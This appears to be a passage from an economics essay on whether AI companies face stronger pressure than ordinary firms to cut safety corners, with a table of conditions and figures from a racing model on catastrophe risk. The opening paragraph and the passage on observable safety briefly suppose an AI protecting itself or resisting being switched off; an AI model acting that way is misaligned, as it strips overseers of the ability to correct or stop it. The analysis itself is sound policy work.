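A corporation could also make an AI harder to stop. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, a forum post, points out that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence. Shutting it down might be harder than shutting down the New York Stock Exchange. The AI's owner would have lawyers, lobbyists and shareholders to defend it, regardless of what the AI could do to protect itself.

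The difference between corporations and machines may also shrink. As Rendall and colleagues noted, AI coding agents are already crucial to building AI. The more of a company's work they do, the fewer employees are in a position to refuse.

### Testing the comparison with ordinary firms

Past business scandals are a good guide to AI companies only if both face similar conditions. In the table, "stronger" means AI companies have more reason to cut corners than ordinary firms do.

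| Condition | Pressure on AI companies | How well we know this |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the first prize | Probably much stronger | Poorly, because nobody has measured how much it helps to be first |
| Who bears the loss | Stronger, although leaders would suffer in a catastrophe too | Well for everyday harm, poorly for catastrophes |
| Flexible prices | Weaker for safeguards that annoy customers, but little help with delays | Poorly |
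| Observable safety | Stronger | Fairly well, since even expert testers are often unsure |
| Legal liability | Similar for ordinary harm, stronger for catastrophes | Partly, because much of the law is unsettled |
| Number of rivals | Weaker than in crowded markets | The number is well known, but its effect comes mostly from models |
| Not-for-profit origins | Weaker at first, but less so over time | The history is well known, but its effect on conduct is not |

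In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe depends partly on how much being early helps a company win the commercial prize. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. Gan chose this advantage to make the companies race at the speed he had assumed, rather than basing it on observation. If being early mattered half as much, the companies would spend 8 percent of their computing power on making AI more capable instead of 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. If it mattered twice as much, the chance of catastrophe would rise to 81 percent. Askell and colleagues doubted that being first is always an advantage, because later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also thought that the race might have no finish line, but that companies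 would still have a reason to hurry to stay ahead, especially if the gaps were small.

Blankenship did not work underground in his own mine, but AI leaders could die in a catastrophe they caused. That gives them a selfish reason to be careful, though it is weak compared with the prize. In Gan's model, three companies acting together would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard (close to a probability when risks are small) by 0.25 points. A company that chose for itself and counted only its own share of the harm would require a reduction of 0.75 points if being early did not help it win the prize, and 8.3 points if it were in a race.

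Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's main result requires that companies set their own prices. AI companies do, so one whose model refuses too many requests can charge less for it. But a discount cannot make up for arriving late. By Gan's figures, falling a month behind two equally advanced rivals cuts a company's chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, the expected loss is about $16 billion. Nobody seems to have measured how far lower prices can offset what AI companies lose by behaving better.

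Customers soon notice if an AI model gets facts wrong, but they can't tell whether it would help a terrorist or resist being switched off. Outside evaluators may help, though OpenAI's testers could not say whether its Astra model was safe. It also helps that there are only a few leading companies, and each is likely to be blamed for its own failures.

**Legal liability.** A company is judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay for the harm it causes, which gives it less reason to fear a lawsuit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that this is a problem among the major AI developers. It also argues that they would probably escape liability for some harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because a victim could not prove which system was responsible. But no company can pay more than it owns, so even a large one could not cover the largest disasters.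 A company worth $1 trillion that takes a 1 percent risk of doing $10 trillion of harm imposes an expected loss of $100 billion on other people, but can expect to pay at most $10 billion.

**Number of rivals.** Having few competitors should help, because they can watch each other and reach agreements more easily. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four, assuming that adding a company does not by itself add danger. When he assumed instead that each company brings its own danger, total risk still rose with each company added, up to five, even though each might race less hard. But a small number of rivals is not much reassurance, since Boeing had only one major rival.

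**Not-for-profit origins.** OpenAI began in 2015 as a not-for-profit that promised to benefit humanity without needing to make money. In 2019 it created a structure that let investors earn a limited profit, because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees later left to found Anthropic, which also came to think it had to sell products. This history fits Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that not-for-profits would behave like their for-profit rivals under very intense competition. But building frontier AI would be expensive even without competitors, so OpenAI might have needed investors anyway.
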